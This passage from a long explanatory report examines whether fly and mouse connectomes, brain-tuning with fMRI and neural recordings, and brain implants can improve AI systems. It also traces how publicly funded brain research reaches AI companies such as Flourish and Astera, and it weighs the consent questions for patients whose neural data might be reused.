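The fly network's error was about 0.51, so its advantage had been large, and a fair start removed all of it. But Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, which shows almost nothing about how well they would eventually perform. Dhiman also made only about 0.17 swaps per connection, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the connections in place. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection and trained their networks fully, also from random starting weights, so Dhiman's result doesn't overturn theirs.

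Rewiring can also give the control an advantage. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) describes evolving populations of simulated animals that searched for food by smell and sometimes had to escape a predator. Some had a compressed version of the fly's wiring and others had rewired brains. After 600 generations, the rewired animals scored about 0.2 points higher on fitness. For comparison, fly-wired animals scored about 2.4 in a later experiment.

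Shortcuts like the one in the four-neuron example caused the difference. In the fly, 0.012% of the output from smell neurons goes straight to the neurons that command movement. Ordinary rewiring raised that to more than 10%. Park then made controls that kept every connection leaving a sensory neuron or entering a movement neuron and shuffled only the rest. The average difference fell to between 0.00 and 0.07 against these controls, within the range Park had chosen to treat as equal. Adding shortcuts to the fly's own wiring raised its fitness by 0.44, while an equally large change at the same boundary without shortcuts did not change it.

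The rewired animals' lead therefore doesn't show that the fly's interior wiring is bad, but that wiring gave no advantage in a fair comparison either. The animals never evolved the ability to learn which smells meant food, and a task that required this learning might have given a different result.

The choice of settings is another source of error. A modeller has to choose values for what the map leaves out, such as how fast synapses change, and often adjusts them until the real wiring works. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how this affects a model of the fly's centre for learning smells. The model with the real wiring remembered smells better than a version with shuffled cells by nine percentage points, and the gap was the same when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from living flies, the real wiring did nine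 points worse than the shuffled version. At the most realistic setting it failed to learn at all, which suggests that the model lacks something a fly has.

That last comparison matters most to a biologist. An engineer can use settings that no fly could have, so the separately tuned comparison is the relevant one for AI, and the real wiring performed better in it. But Liu found that shuffling cells of the same type among themselves made no clear difference in 97% of settings. The benefit therefore came from how cell types connect, which is a much coarser pattern than a map of every synapse.

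### Wiring that suits a body

Evolution had to build brains from living tissue, where long fibres take up space and use energy. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) trained a network with the fly's wiring to tell circles from stars, and it got 64% right. Networks with randomly redirected connections got 70%, because their many long connections spread information across the brain faster. The fly's wiring did best only when compared with networks that had the same total wire length and the same mix of long and short connections.

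Adding connections in software doesn't require adding wire to an ordinary chip, so a developer would prefer the random network. The fly's sparing use of wire could matter more to someone designing a chip with physical connections between artificial neurons.

Even a circuit with a specialised job doesn't always beat its rewired copies. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes earlier tests on the 434 neurons that track which way a fly is facing. The real circuit was better than 24 of 30 rewired copies at holding a direction steady, too few to rule out luck. All 30 copies were better than the real circuit at updating the direction as the fly turned.

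Human data suggest the same, though they come from much coarser maps of the links between brain regions. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, found that the adult human network outperformed rewired versions mostly because of which connections had the large weights, and only slightly because of which regions were connected. A network generated by a simple mathematical rule, with mostly local connections and a few long ones, did as well as the human network or better.

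### The embodied fly

The best-known use of a connectome in software is a virtual fly that Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation, showed in a video in March 2026. The fly followed a taste to some food, stopped to clean dust off itself and then ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes it as a combination of brain and body models that other researchers had already published, though many people took it for an uploaded animal.

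The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons connected as in the adult female fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information between brain and body. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the wiring. The program then reads the activity of only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. For example, activity in one pair makes the fly turn, and in another neuron makes it walk forward.

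Those neurons set only the direction and speed of movement. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body. The model can't learn, and it has no hunger or hormones. The company calls the fly's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. It had not yet given the body an escape response. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

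The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is harsher, although the foundation promotes research on brain emulation. It argues that the wiring acts as a switch for ready-made movements, and that in such a simple world even random signals could look like fly behaviour. Its criticism of the walking is fair, but its criticism of the brain model probably goes too far, because earlier work showed that the same model, without a body, links sugar to feeding neurons and touch to grooming neurons.

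The virtual fly is a partial emulation, as the critic of emulation research uses the term, but it offers AI developers almost nothing. Its most impressive skill, walking, came from ordinary machine learning.

### What this means for frontier AI

None of these experiments gives a leading AI company a reason to copy a fly's wiring. Comparison with a rewired control is the right way to test whether wiring matters, but a company needs to know whether the fly's wiring beats the best network it could otherwise build for the same money. No team has shown that it does, and FlyGM and FlyVision both cost more to run than the ordinary networks they were compared with.

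The tests also used small networks. The KAIST network, the largest trained network discussed here, has 25.6 million connections, but leading language models have thousands of times as many weights. A helpful starting structure usually matters most when a network has little training data, and may matter less as data and computing power grow. A fly's wiring could therefore help a small robot or a low-power chip without improving a frontier model.

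This evidence is weaker for mammals, because the cortex may have a general-purpose organisation that a fly's brain lacks, and nobody has run a comparable test on a large, fully proofread piece of cortex. A wiring map may also show little about how the cortex learns, and a learning rule would be more valuable to AI than any particular set of connections.

A decisive experiment would measure whether the benefit survives growth. Researchers would take the fly's wiring, or later a mouse's, and use its pattern to build networks of increasing size, perhaps from 25 million to 25 billion weights. They would train all of them on ordinary text or robot data and compare them with three alternatives:

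- rewired networks that also keep the fly's two-way connections, cell types and route lengths;
- networks generated from a simple recipe, with no brain data;
- the best standard design, such as a transformer, given the same amount of computation.

Each design would need separate tuning, with the same budget, and several runs. If the measured wiring beat all three alternatives and kept or widened its lead as the networks grew, brain maps would be directly useful to frontier AI. If it beat the transformer but only matched the rewired networks, the advantage would come from a few statistics that anyone could write down in a sentence, so restricting access to the full map would protect very little. If the transformer pulled ahead as the networks grew, copying the wiring would not be a useful way to build large models.

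Small versions of this experiment are cheap. Cho and colleagues ran each training job on a single consumer graphics card, and anyone can download the male fly map. Only a wealthy laboratory could pay for a large version, and it would have little reason to unless smaller networks had already shown a growing advantage. Outsiders might therefore get some warning, if the people who ran the small tests published their results.

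## Can brain recordings and implants be used to train AI?

Brain recordings show a living brain at work, whereas a connectome shows the structure of a dead one. AI developers could use recordings and implants in three ways. They could use brain activity as an extra training signal, adjusting a model until its internal activity resembles a person's. They could train a model on the neural activity itself, much as they train a language model on text. Or they could use implants to let people exchange information with AI faster than by typing or speaking.

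Most existing brain recordings come from researchers who weren't trying to improve AI. *Human brain data*, a review of the subject, notes that neuroscientists usually scan people to understand how the brain works in a particular situation. Others can then reuse the scans to improve AI systems, which is a very direct form of spillover.

### Brain activity as a training signal

The usual method is called brain-tuning. Researchers start with a finished AI model and give it the same story or pictures that a volunteer saw or heard in a scanner. A small added layer tries to predict the scan from the model's internal activity. Training then changes the model itself, so that the prediction improves. To stop the model from losing its original skill, researchers can train it on both goals at once:

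total error = error on the original task + *w* × error in predicting the brain

The number *w* sets how much the brain data count. After training, the model runs without the added layer or any further scans.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, trained three small speech models using brain recordings from eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in a scanner. The recordings were made with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. After this brain-tuning, the models generally got better at tasks such as identifying speech sounds and words, but not at recognising emotions.

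The team ran several controls to test whether the brain data caused the improvement. Neither models tuned on scans that didn't match the audio nor models only trained further on the same stories improved. Tuning on the internal activity of a larger speech model helped, but generally less than tuning on the scans, so the matched scans contained something useful. However, the two tasks that brain-tuning helped most were also the two that improved when the team used the activity of text-based language models instead of scans.

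*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) followed this up on those two tasks, using pooled scans from three people who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. The gains grew with the amount of data until they matched the gains from tuning on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. An AI company can run a language model on as much material as it likes for far less than it costs to scan people, so it has little reason to prefer the scans.

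The evidence for text models is also mixed. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to predict brain activity badly did worse on language tests than comparison models that kept the ability to predict it. Brain-tuned models did better than the comparison models. An AI company would care most about how brain-tuned models compare with the untouched originals, and there the brain-tuned models did better in most settings but worse in some.

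Brain-tuning made image models slightly less accurate. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tuned image models on six sets of human and monkey recordings. In one model, the match with brain activity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, where 1 is the best score the noisy data allow. Its accuracy at recognising photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, even though its training included photographs throughout. Accuracy fell with all six datasets, and the other image models showed the same trade-off.

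Gokce and colleagues also compared more than 600 models without brain-tuning. A design modelled on the visual system matched the brain well after very little training. Transformers matched the brain poorly at first but overtook that design when trained on more data. This suggests that borrowing from the brain helps most when data are scarce.

*Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (Kapitonova and Ball, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments that used recordings from the visual cortex of mice or monkeys to make image models more robust to distorted pictures or deliberate attacks. That robustness might be worth a small loss of accuracy, especially to someone who wants AI to be safer.

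### Teaching a simulated arm

The most encouraging recent result comes from Kapitonova and Ball's own experiment, in which they trained small networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. As an extra training signal, they used other teams' published recordings of neurons in the motor cortex of three monkeys. Training rewarded a network when the patterns across its units rose and fell together with those across a monkey's neurons during the same reach.

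The table shows the typical error of one kind of network at the end of a reach, in millimetres along each axis. The figures are converted from the squared errors that Kapitonova and Ball report.

| Extra training signal | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 | Monkey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Neural recordings | 5.8 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Neural recordings matched to the wrong reaches | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
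| Records of the monkey's hand movements | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The neural recordings clearly helped, but they helped much only when matched to the right reaches. Records of the monkeys' hand movements helped nearly as much. Across two kinds of network, three monkeys and three sets of targets, the neural recordings gave the lowest error in 10 of 18 comparisons and the hand movements in the other 8. When the researchers combined the results, the neural recordings had a statistically significant lead over hand movements on two of the three sets of targets.

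A robotics company would probably not pay for recordings from electrodes in a monkey's brain to gain a few millimetres of accuracy, since a camera can record hand movements from anyone. But these recordings were already public, so reusing them cost almost nothing. Kapitonova and Ball, who both work for a company, NeuroMentum AI, as well as a university, hope to extend the method to real robots and possibly to human data.

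People can also teach a robot by watching it. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a signal that appears when someone notices a mistake, and the signal can serve as a penalty in the robot's training. *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* lists such experiments and describes robotics as one of the most promising uses of brain data. AI companies already collect enormous numbers of human ratings through button presses, so brain signals would have to be faster or more informative to be worth the trouble.

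### How much data a brain can supply

Implants seem to offer far more data than a scanner. Suppose an implant has 1,024 electrodes and measures the voltage at each one 20,000 times a second, storing every measurement as a 10-bit number:

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 204.8 million bits a second

That is about 205 megabits a second. Over ten hours a day, it comes to some 336 terabytes a year from one person.

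Most of this is background noise, because the implant has to sample quickly to catch the brief spikes produced when neurons fire. If each electrode detected ten spikes a second, the implant could report only which electrode detected each spike (10 bits) and in which millisecond of that second (another 10 bits). That would take about 0.2 megabits a second, a thousandth of the original stream. The rate of ten spikes a second is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the raw data rate is a poor measure of useful information.

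The amount a person experiences also limits how much training data brain recordings can provide. Someone who hears 2.5 words a second for ten hours a day hears about 33 million words a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word pieces, or roughly 11 trillion words.

| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| One volunteer in the first brain-tuning experiment on speech | about 58,000 |
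| One person in a year | 33 million |
| Neuralink's 21 trial participants in a year | 690 million |
| Llama 3's training text | about 11 trillion |

The first row assumes the same speaking rate, and the third assumes that all 21 participants record for ten hours every day. Even then, they would need about 16,000 years to hear as many words as Llama 3 trained on. At the same daily rate, a million people with implants would need four months, but nobody expects that many implants soon.

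This shows that brain recordings can't replace text as the main material for training a language model, but they may still be useful. A company could collect the words with a microphone, so it would want the recordings for whatever the brain adds to each word, such as how the listener understood it. Moussa and colleagues had 11,543 scans of each person, with 30,000 to 50,000 usable measurements in each scan. That is roughly 8,000 measurements per word, although the scans were two seconds apart, so each one blurred about five words together.

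All three speech models improved after further training on a small amount of audio. It was less than 1% of what two of them had originally learned from, and the third had originally learned from 680,000 hours. So a little brain data can have a noticeable effect. It is harder to tell whether brain data can add anything that a large model couldn't learn from other sources. In the speech experiments, using a language model to train the speech models worked just as well.

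### Models trained on neural activity

Some teams train AI on brain data to predict brain activity. They call these models foundation models, meaning large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many purposes. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, and that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars.

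Meta's TRIBE v2 model takes a film, a sound recording or a text and predicts the fMRI response of someone who watches, hears or reads it. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* stresses that the model cannot work in reverse to read someone's thoughts. On the best data, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the average response of a group, so they account for about a sixth of the variation in that response (0.4² = 0.16).

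TRIBE v2 does little to make AI more capable, because it relies on existing AI models to process the film, sound or text. It learns to predict brain scans from those models' internal activity, so most of the benefit goes to neuroscience. The same is true of the "digital twin" that Weiler describes in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex.

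Synchron's project is closer to medicine. In March 2025 the company announced Chiral, which it calls a foundation model of human cognition and plans to train on data from people who use its implants. As with China's plan to pool brain signals, the hope is that new patients would need less practice. That hope is reasonable, since neuroscientists have found that the collective activity of many neurons follows similar patterns in different individuals. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives this as a reason that pooling data across individuals succeeds. Chiral might become a very good decoder, but its training data are unlikely to reveal how people think, because Synchron's implant has only 16 electrodes and very few people have one.

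### Stanford's digital twin

Private donors are funding the largest new effort, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 170 times as much as the story-listening scans Moussa and Toneva used.

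The team will record each person with a powerful fMRI machine, which locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and with a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields and follows activity from one millisecond to the next. In the first of ten campaigns, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The researchers hope that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will predict brain activity in more detail than either scanner can measure, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

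The stated aims of the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) are to advance neuroscience and improve the treatment of brain disorders. The project promises to make its data and models freely available to researchers worldwide, though access to some data may be controlled. If brain-tuning improves with scale, this is the dataset most likely to show it. AI developers could then benefit from a medical project without having paid for it.

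### Whether prediction brings understanding

Neuroscientists disagree about what they will learn from these models. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, who also led the survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

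*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) shows how successful predictions of brain activity can mislead. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. Longer written words usually contain more sounds, so a model that encodes word length can appear to represent sound as well. When Toneva's team removed the information about word length, the models could no longer predict this activity. The team could spot the error because neuroscientists already understand that part of the brain fairly well. In less familiar regions, a similar coincidence could go unnoticed.

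Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, likewise caution that predicting brain activity well doesn't guarantee understanding it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* presents the case for doing without that understanding. Scientists like simple theories partly because people can hold them in their heads, but AI doesn't need theories to be that simple. If its predictions led to better drugs or brain stimulation, patients would benefit even if nobody could explain why the treatments worked.

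AI developers would gain less from a foundation model that predicts the cortex well if nobody can interpret it, because they couldn't extract the cortex's learning rule and write it into software. Current models may not contain the learning rule at all, since they mostly predict how a brain responds to a stimulus, not how its synapses change afterwards.

An uninterpretable model could still be useful for training other AI systems. In one of the experiments on robust vision, researchers trained a model to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex, then used its predictions to train an image classifier. A model of the human brain could similarly supply unlimited artificial recordings for brain-tuning. But those recordings would contain only what the model had learned from real scans and from the AI systems inside it. An AI developer using a model like TRIBE v2 would therefore partly be training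 one AI system to imitate another.

### Implants as a faster link to AI

By contrast, Merge Labs said it wanted to bridge biological and artificial intelligence when it launched publicly in January 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company, and OpenAI was among its investors at launch. *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator* (Rice, 2026) mentions it among the companies moving towards combining genetic methods with hardware. Merge Labs intends to connect people to AI, but it could build on medical research that others did without that intention.

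Some people hope that brain implants will let us communicate with AI more quickly and naturally than we can with a keyboard. Current implants are a long way from this. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported an implant that decoded speech at about 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary talking. Such an implant greatly helps people who cannot speak, but those who can would communicate faster by talking.

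Even a much better implant might not advance AI much. The 205 megabits a second in the earlier example is the rate at which data leaves the device, and a person has far less than that to say each second. Dictating a 200-word request to an AI agent at 2.5 words a second takes 80 seconds. An implant that doubled the speed would save 40 seconds on a task that might then take the agent several hours. Deciding what to ask for and checking the result would usually take longer than dictating the request.

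An implant might also convey things people don't put into words, such as doubt or surprise. AI companies could use those signals as ratings of a model's answers, just as robots have learned from people's reactions to mistakes. This could help people supervise AI as well as make it more capable. But it would probably require implants in many healthy people, and so far almost everyone with an implant has a serious medical reason for it.

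### Which use could advance AI

Of the three uses, training models on brain activity is the most likely to advance AI directly, because experiments have already produced small improvements. It has the best chance where ordinary data are scarce or miss something important, as with robot movement and robustness. It is much less likely to improve a leading language model, which already has trillions of words to train on and can learn from other models.

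Experiments so far have used small models, so we don't know what would happen at a larger scale. A useful test would give two teams the same budget to improve the same large model. One would spend it on collecting and using brain recordings, and the other on ordinary data or computing power. A second version would let the first team use public recordings for free, since spillover would usually happen that way. If brain recordings helped more than the alternatives, and their advantage grew with the size of the model, medical recordings would become valuable to AI companies. No published experiment has come close to showing this.

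### What volunteers and patients agreed to

Brain-tuning has mostly relied on volunteers rather than patients. The scans used in the speech experiments came from a language study in which volunteers listened to stories, and the researchers released them for others to use. The volunteers may not have expected their scans to be used to improve speech software, but the release allowed this use.

It is much less clear what implant patients have agreed to. A patient could reasonably consent to three quite different uses of a recording:

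- adjusting the decoder that the patient relies on;
- training a shared decoder for future patients;
- training AI that has nothing to do with implants.

Agreeing to the first doesn't imply agreeing to the others. Chiral falls under the second, and many patients would probably be glad to help the next person. There is no public evidence that implant patients in general have knowingly agreed to the third, or that companies have used patients' recordings that way.

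The general rules for federally funded research in the United States usually let scientists train AI on brain recordings without asking participants again, once someone has removed the identifying details. Since 2019, consent forms for new studies have had to say whether data might be reused in this de-identified form, but they don't have to mention AI. Privately funded company trials may fall under different rules, and several US states have added their own protections for neural data.

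Consent is also harder to withdraw from AI training than from an ordinary study, because deleting a recording doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Patients who depend on the company's implant to speak may find it hard to refuse consent at all. Kapitonova and Ball acknowledge that moving from monkey to human recordings would raise new privacy questions, and want researchers to address them from the start.

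Better consent would protect patients but do little to control spillover. Patients can decide whether a company may use their recordings, but they have no say over published findings based on those recordings, or over an engineer who leaves for an AI company. Many patients might also agree to let their recordings train AI if asked, since someone who can speak again through an AI decoder has good reason to want AI to improve.

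## How public brain research reaches AI companies

Wiring diagrams and brain recordings have contributed little to leading AI systems so far, but some investors are now funding a search for something more useful in the brain. Flourish, an American start-up, raised about $500 million for this in 2026, and the Astera Institute, a research non-profit, has committed more than $1 billion. Both can build on decades of neuroscience that governments and charities paid for. The links between public research and AI companies are easiest to see in people's careers and in data that anyone can download.

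### An intelligence agency's brain map

MICrONS, the programme behind the mouse cortex map, was an AI project from the start. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, invited proposals in January 2015 and set aside $100 million, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Jacob Vogelstein, who ran the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning". Intelligence analysts can recognise an unfamiliar object after seeing it once or twice, whereas the software of the time needed thousands of examples.

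Vogelstein explained the plan in an interview with New, *5 Q’s for Dr. Jacob Vogelstein, Program Manager at IARPA*. Neuroscientists had long suspected that the cortex repeats a standard circuit, with copies side by side to cover the whole visual field and more copies for later stages of processing. Nobody had seen such a circuit at work, because it was thought to contain tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, while electrodes picked up only a handful and brain scanners averaged over millions. The teams would therefore record the activity of a piece of visual cortex, map the wiring of the same piece, work out what the circuit computes and write that into software. They would start with a cube a tenth of a millimetre across and then move to a cubic millimetre, a thousand times the volume.

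The consortium put its map of the cortex online in 2021 and published ten papers about it in April 2025, more than four years after the programme's planned end. The benefit to AI is harder to find. IARPA's *MICrONS* reports that in 2019 an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art for the first time, and that by the end the teams had delivered image-recognition algorithms that coped better with noise. IARPA doesn't mention any product that uses them. In 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a language model, could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI had achieved this by using more text and computing power, without a map of the cortex.

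John Ngai, who directs the US government's main brain research programme, is more positive. IARPA had asked whether learning how the brain learns can improve AI, and in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he writes that the answer is now closer to "yes". But the results he lists are discoveries about the brain, such as how certain cells slow down circuits, and he describes the influence on AI models as still to come. He also describes how IARPA's programme helped neuroscience. Other researchers used its tools to reconstruct a piece of human brain, and it led to the current effort to map a whole mouse brain.

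### From brain mapping to Flourish

Jacob Vogelstein later co-founded Catalio Capital Management, which invests in young biomedical companies, according to The Org's *R. Jacob Vogelstein*. Catalio has invested in Flourish. Joshua Vogelstein, a professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University, co-founded the Open Connectome Project, which put brain-mapping data online for other researchers to analyse. Catalio, where he is a venture partner, lists him as a co-founder of Flourish. He also co-founded Gigantum, a data-science software company that the chip company Nvidia bought.

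Careers like these don't prove that any particular finding reached an AI company. An investor may like a start-up for reasons unrelated to a programme he ran years earlier. But someone who has worked with connectomes for years knows which data are reliable and which analyses have already failed. Almost none of that knowledge is in the published files, so such a person can save a new company a lot of time.

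Thomas Reardon, Flourish's best-known founder, started the Microsoft project that became Internet Explorer. He later co-founded CTRL-labs, a brain-computer interface company that developed a wristband to read the electrical signals controlling the hand. Meta bought CTRL-labs in 2019 for up to $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. Reardon then led the work on Meta's Neural Band, which lets people control smart glasses with small hand gestures.

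CTRL-labs worked entirely outside the skull, with signals from the wrist that reveal very little about how the cortex learns. It seems to have contributed mainly money and contacts to Flourish. Lux Capital and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, backed both companies, and Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) notes that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux. Still, the sale shows that a large AI company will pay a great deal for a team that can read signals from the nervous system. The owners of a medical implant company could accept a similar offer years after its first patients joined a trial.

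### What Flourish is trying to do

Reardon and a former Amazon executive, Rob Williams, started Flourish in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the new money. The $500 million round is five times the entire budget of MICrONS.

Flourish mainly aims to make AI use less energy. It estimates that a data-centre graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, or 600 watts if a brain runs on 20 watts. It hopes to reduce the card's figure more than tenfold, to under 60 watts. The comparison with a brain is rough, because a large model usually needs several cards, and those cards can serve many users at once.

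Flourish is designing new kinds of AI model for this, not new chips. It plans its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, partly to study cortical columns, narrow stacks of neurons that run through the depth of the cortex. It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continually learning model on consumer devices. It is also developing a memory system to reduce the data needed for training. Zador and colleagues identified the lack of continual learning and the need for so much data as gaps in current AI, so success would matter for much more than electricity costs.

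There are good reasons to doubt that the columns will provide it. MICrONS was based on much the same hope that columns hold a reusable algorithm, and it produced an excellent map but modest software. Some neuroscientists doubt that columns matter at all. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research in 2005 and concluded that the column may have no function. Gershman's objection also applies, since better microscopes may not help a company that doesn't know what pattern it is looking for. However, Flourish has far more money than IARPA had, and brain mapping has become much faster and cheaper since 2015.

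Flourish's plan to buy microscopes also suggests that spillover from the public maps is limited. The company could download the maps if they contained what it needs, but its founders evidently think they will have to collect much of the data themselves.

### Astera's open version

In December 2025 Astera committed at least $600 million over ten years to one of its two programmes, neuroscience research led by Doris Tsao, who is known for discovering how neurons represent faces. She hypothesises that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, as people build sentences from words. Her team will first record large numbers of neurons during many kinds of experience and behaviour to work out this neural code. It will then write patterns of activity into the brain and check whether they produce the perceptions the code predicts. Astera (2025) mentions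 a possible medical use, a visual prosthesis that would give blind people vivid sight instead of a few points of light.

The other programme is trying to build AGI. In February 2026 Astera hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead it, with over $1 billion for the coming decade. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, looks to the brain because companies have put most of their money into scaling transformers and neglected other designs, and because he thinks brain-inspired systems could be easier to align with human values. George's team and Tsao's will work closely together so that discoveries about the brain can suggest experiments in AI, and vice versa.

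Astera's neuroscience is therefore openly meant to advance AI. But a grant officer who saw only the part about vision for blind people would have trouble telling it from a medical project.

McCaleb's safety argument resembles the one for studying the brain's drive circuits, but Astera mostly plans to study the learning circuits. George's team wants to know three things that Steven Byrnes would like people to discover last: how a brain keeps learning, how it plans far ahead, and how it works out which of many actions earned a reward.

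Astera also promises to share what it finds. Tsao's programme will publish only outside traditional journals, to be faster and more open, and is looking for formats that AI systems can use more easily. McCaleb extends the commitment to the AGI work because he thinks many groups working in the open will make better progress than one that keeps its insights to itself. Sharing would prevent any single company from controlling a discovery and let safety researchers study it immediately. But if Astera found the cortex's learning rule, every AI company could have it on the same day. Flourish has a commercial reason to keep such a rule secret, at least for a while. People who fear faster AI more than concentrated power might therefore prefer Flourish's secrecy to Astera's openness.

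### From fly brain to Doom

The *Cell* paper on the male fruit fly map is about differences between the sexes, and the map was not made to advance AI. Its funders included Britain's Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. But within days, software developers were using it to play video games.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2025 | First public version of the map |
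| 8 June 2026 | Version 1.0 |
| 3 September 2026 | Paper in *Cell*, and Google's announcement |
| 7 September 2026 | Demonstrations with Doom and Super Mario 64 |
| October 2026 | KAIST's paper on addition and language |

The release dates come from HHMI Janelia's *Release notes*, and the timing of the first games comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A software engineer at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created the Doom project, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). Others soon had the virtual fly trading cryptocurrency and playing Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music.

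The first version had been online for eleven months by then. Publicity, much of it from Google, set off the craze, so a lack of attention had held people back more than a lack of access.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find. The Beat Saber fly was trained so heavily on one song that it barely needed to see the blocks, and it couldn't play other songs. Some projects added a flexible trained program on top of the fly's wiring, and others retrained the wiring itself. He thought these projects were fun but the connectome was irrelevant to them. Nobody had yet made an intact fly connectome handle the whole path from sensation to movement, which he considers a serious research problem.

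The research papers followed almost as fast. Cho and colleagues at KAIST had trained a network on the fly's wiring by October. In November, *ApproxBrain* (2026) described removing 62,844 neurons from a simulation of the map, 40% of those its method was allowed to remove. This had almost no effect on the signals to the muscles. An engineer might find that useful, since a smaller network takes less computing power to run.

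*Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) may be the most telling paper, though it isn't about AI. It is a mathematical study of the male fly map by a single author with no outside funding. Anthropic's Claude wrote and ran the code, checked the references and helped draft the text. As AI systems get better at this kind of work, people will need less money and training to reuse brain data for biology or AI.

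AI companies can help produce public brain research as well as use it. Google Research has had a connectomics team for more than a decade, and that team helped make the male fly map. Google's parent company also has a stake in Flourish through GV.

### Why funders want the data open

Since January 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants to say how they will manage and share their data. Wellcome has a similar policy. The male fly map has a licence that lets anyone use the map for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they give credit. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the main file, which lists the connections, is 1.1 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone.

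Such rules exist partly so that every laboratory with a question about flies doesn't have to repeat the decades of labour behind the male fly map. Open data also let outsiders find mistakes. The NIH BRAIN Initiative pays researchers to keep correcting and labelling the mouse cortex map, years after its first release.

Maps are also more useful together, because researchers can compare them. By comparing the male fly map with the earlier female one, they found that the two sexes share most of their neurons and that the differences cluster in regions that control decisions and behaviour. About 12% of neurons in the male brain differed in wiring, compared with 4% in the female, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

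The fly map has clearly benefited basic science, but it has not led to any treatment and is unlikely to lead to one soon. Ngai argues that future treatments will target particular faulty circuits, and that scientists everywhere need detailed data to find those circuits. That is plausible, but the medical benefits are still a hope, much like the benefits to AI.

Closing the data would also do the most harm to the wrong people, researchers who can't pay to produce their own. IFP expects a mouse connectome to cost $30 million. Flourish could cover that with 6% of its latest funding round, but the unfunded author who analysed the fly map could not.

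### What "unintended" means when there are buyers

IARPA funded MICrONS to improve AI, but the project mostly produced neuroscience. Medical and scientific funders paid for the male fly map to advance neuroscience, and AI researchers were training networks on it a month after the paper came out. In neither case could anyone have predicted from the scientists' stated purpose how people would use the results.

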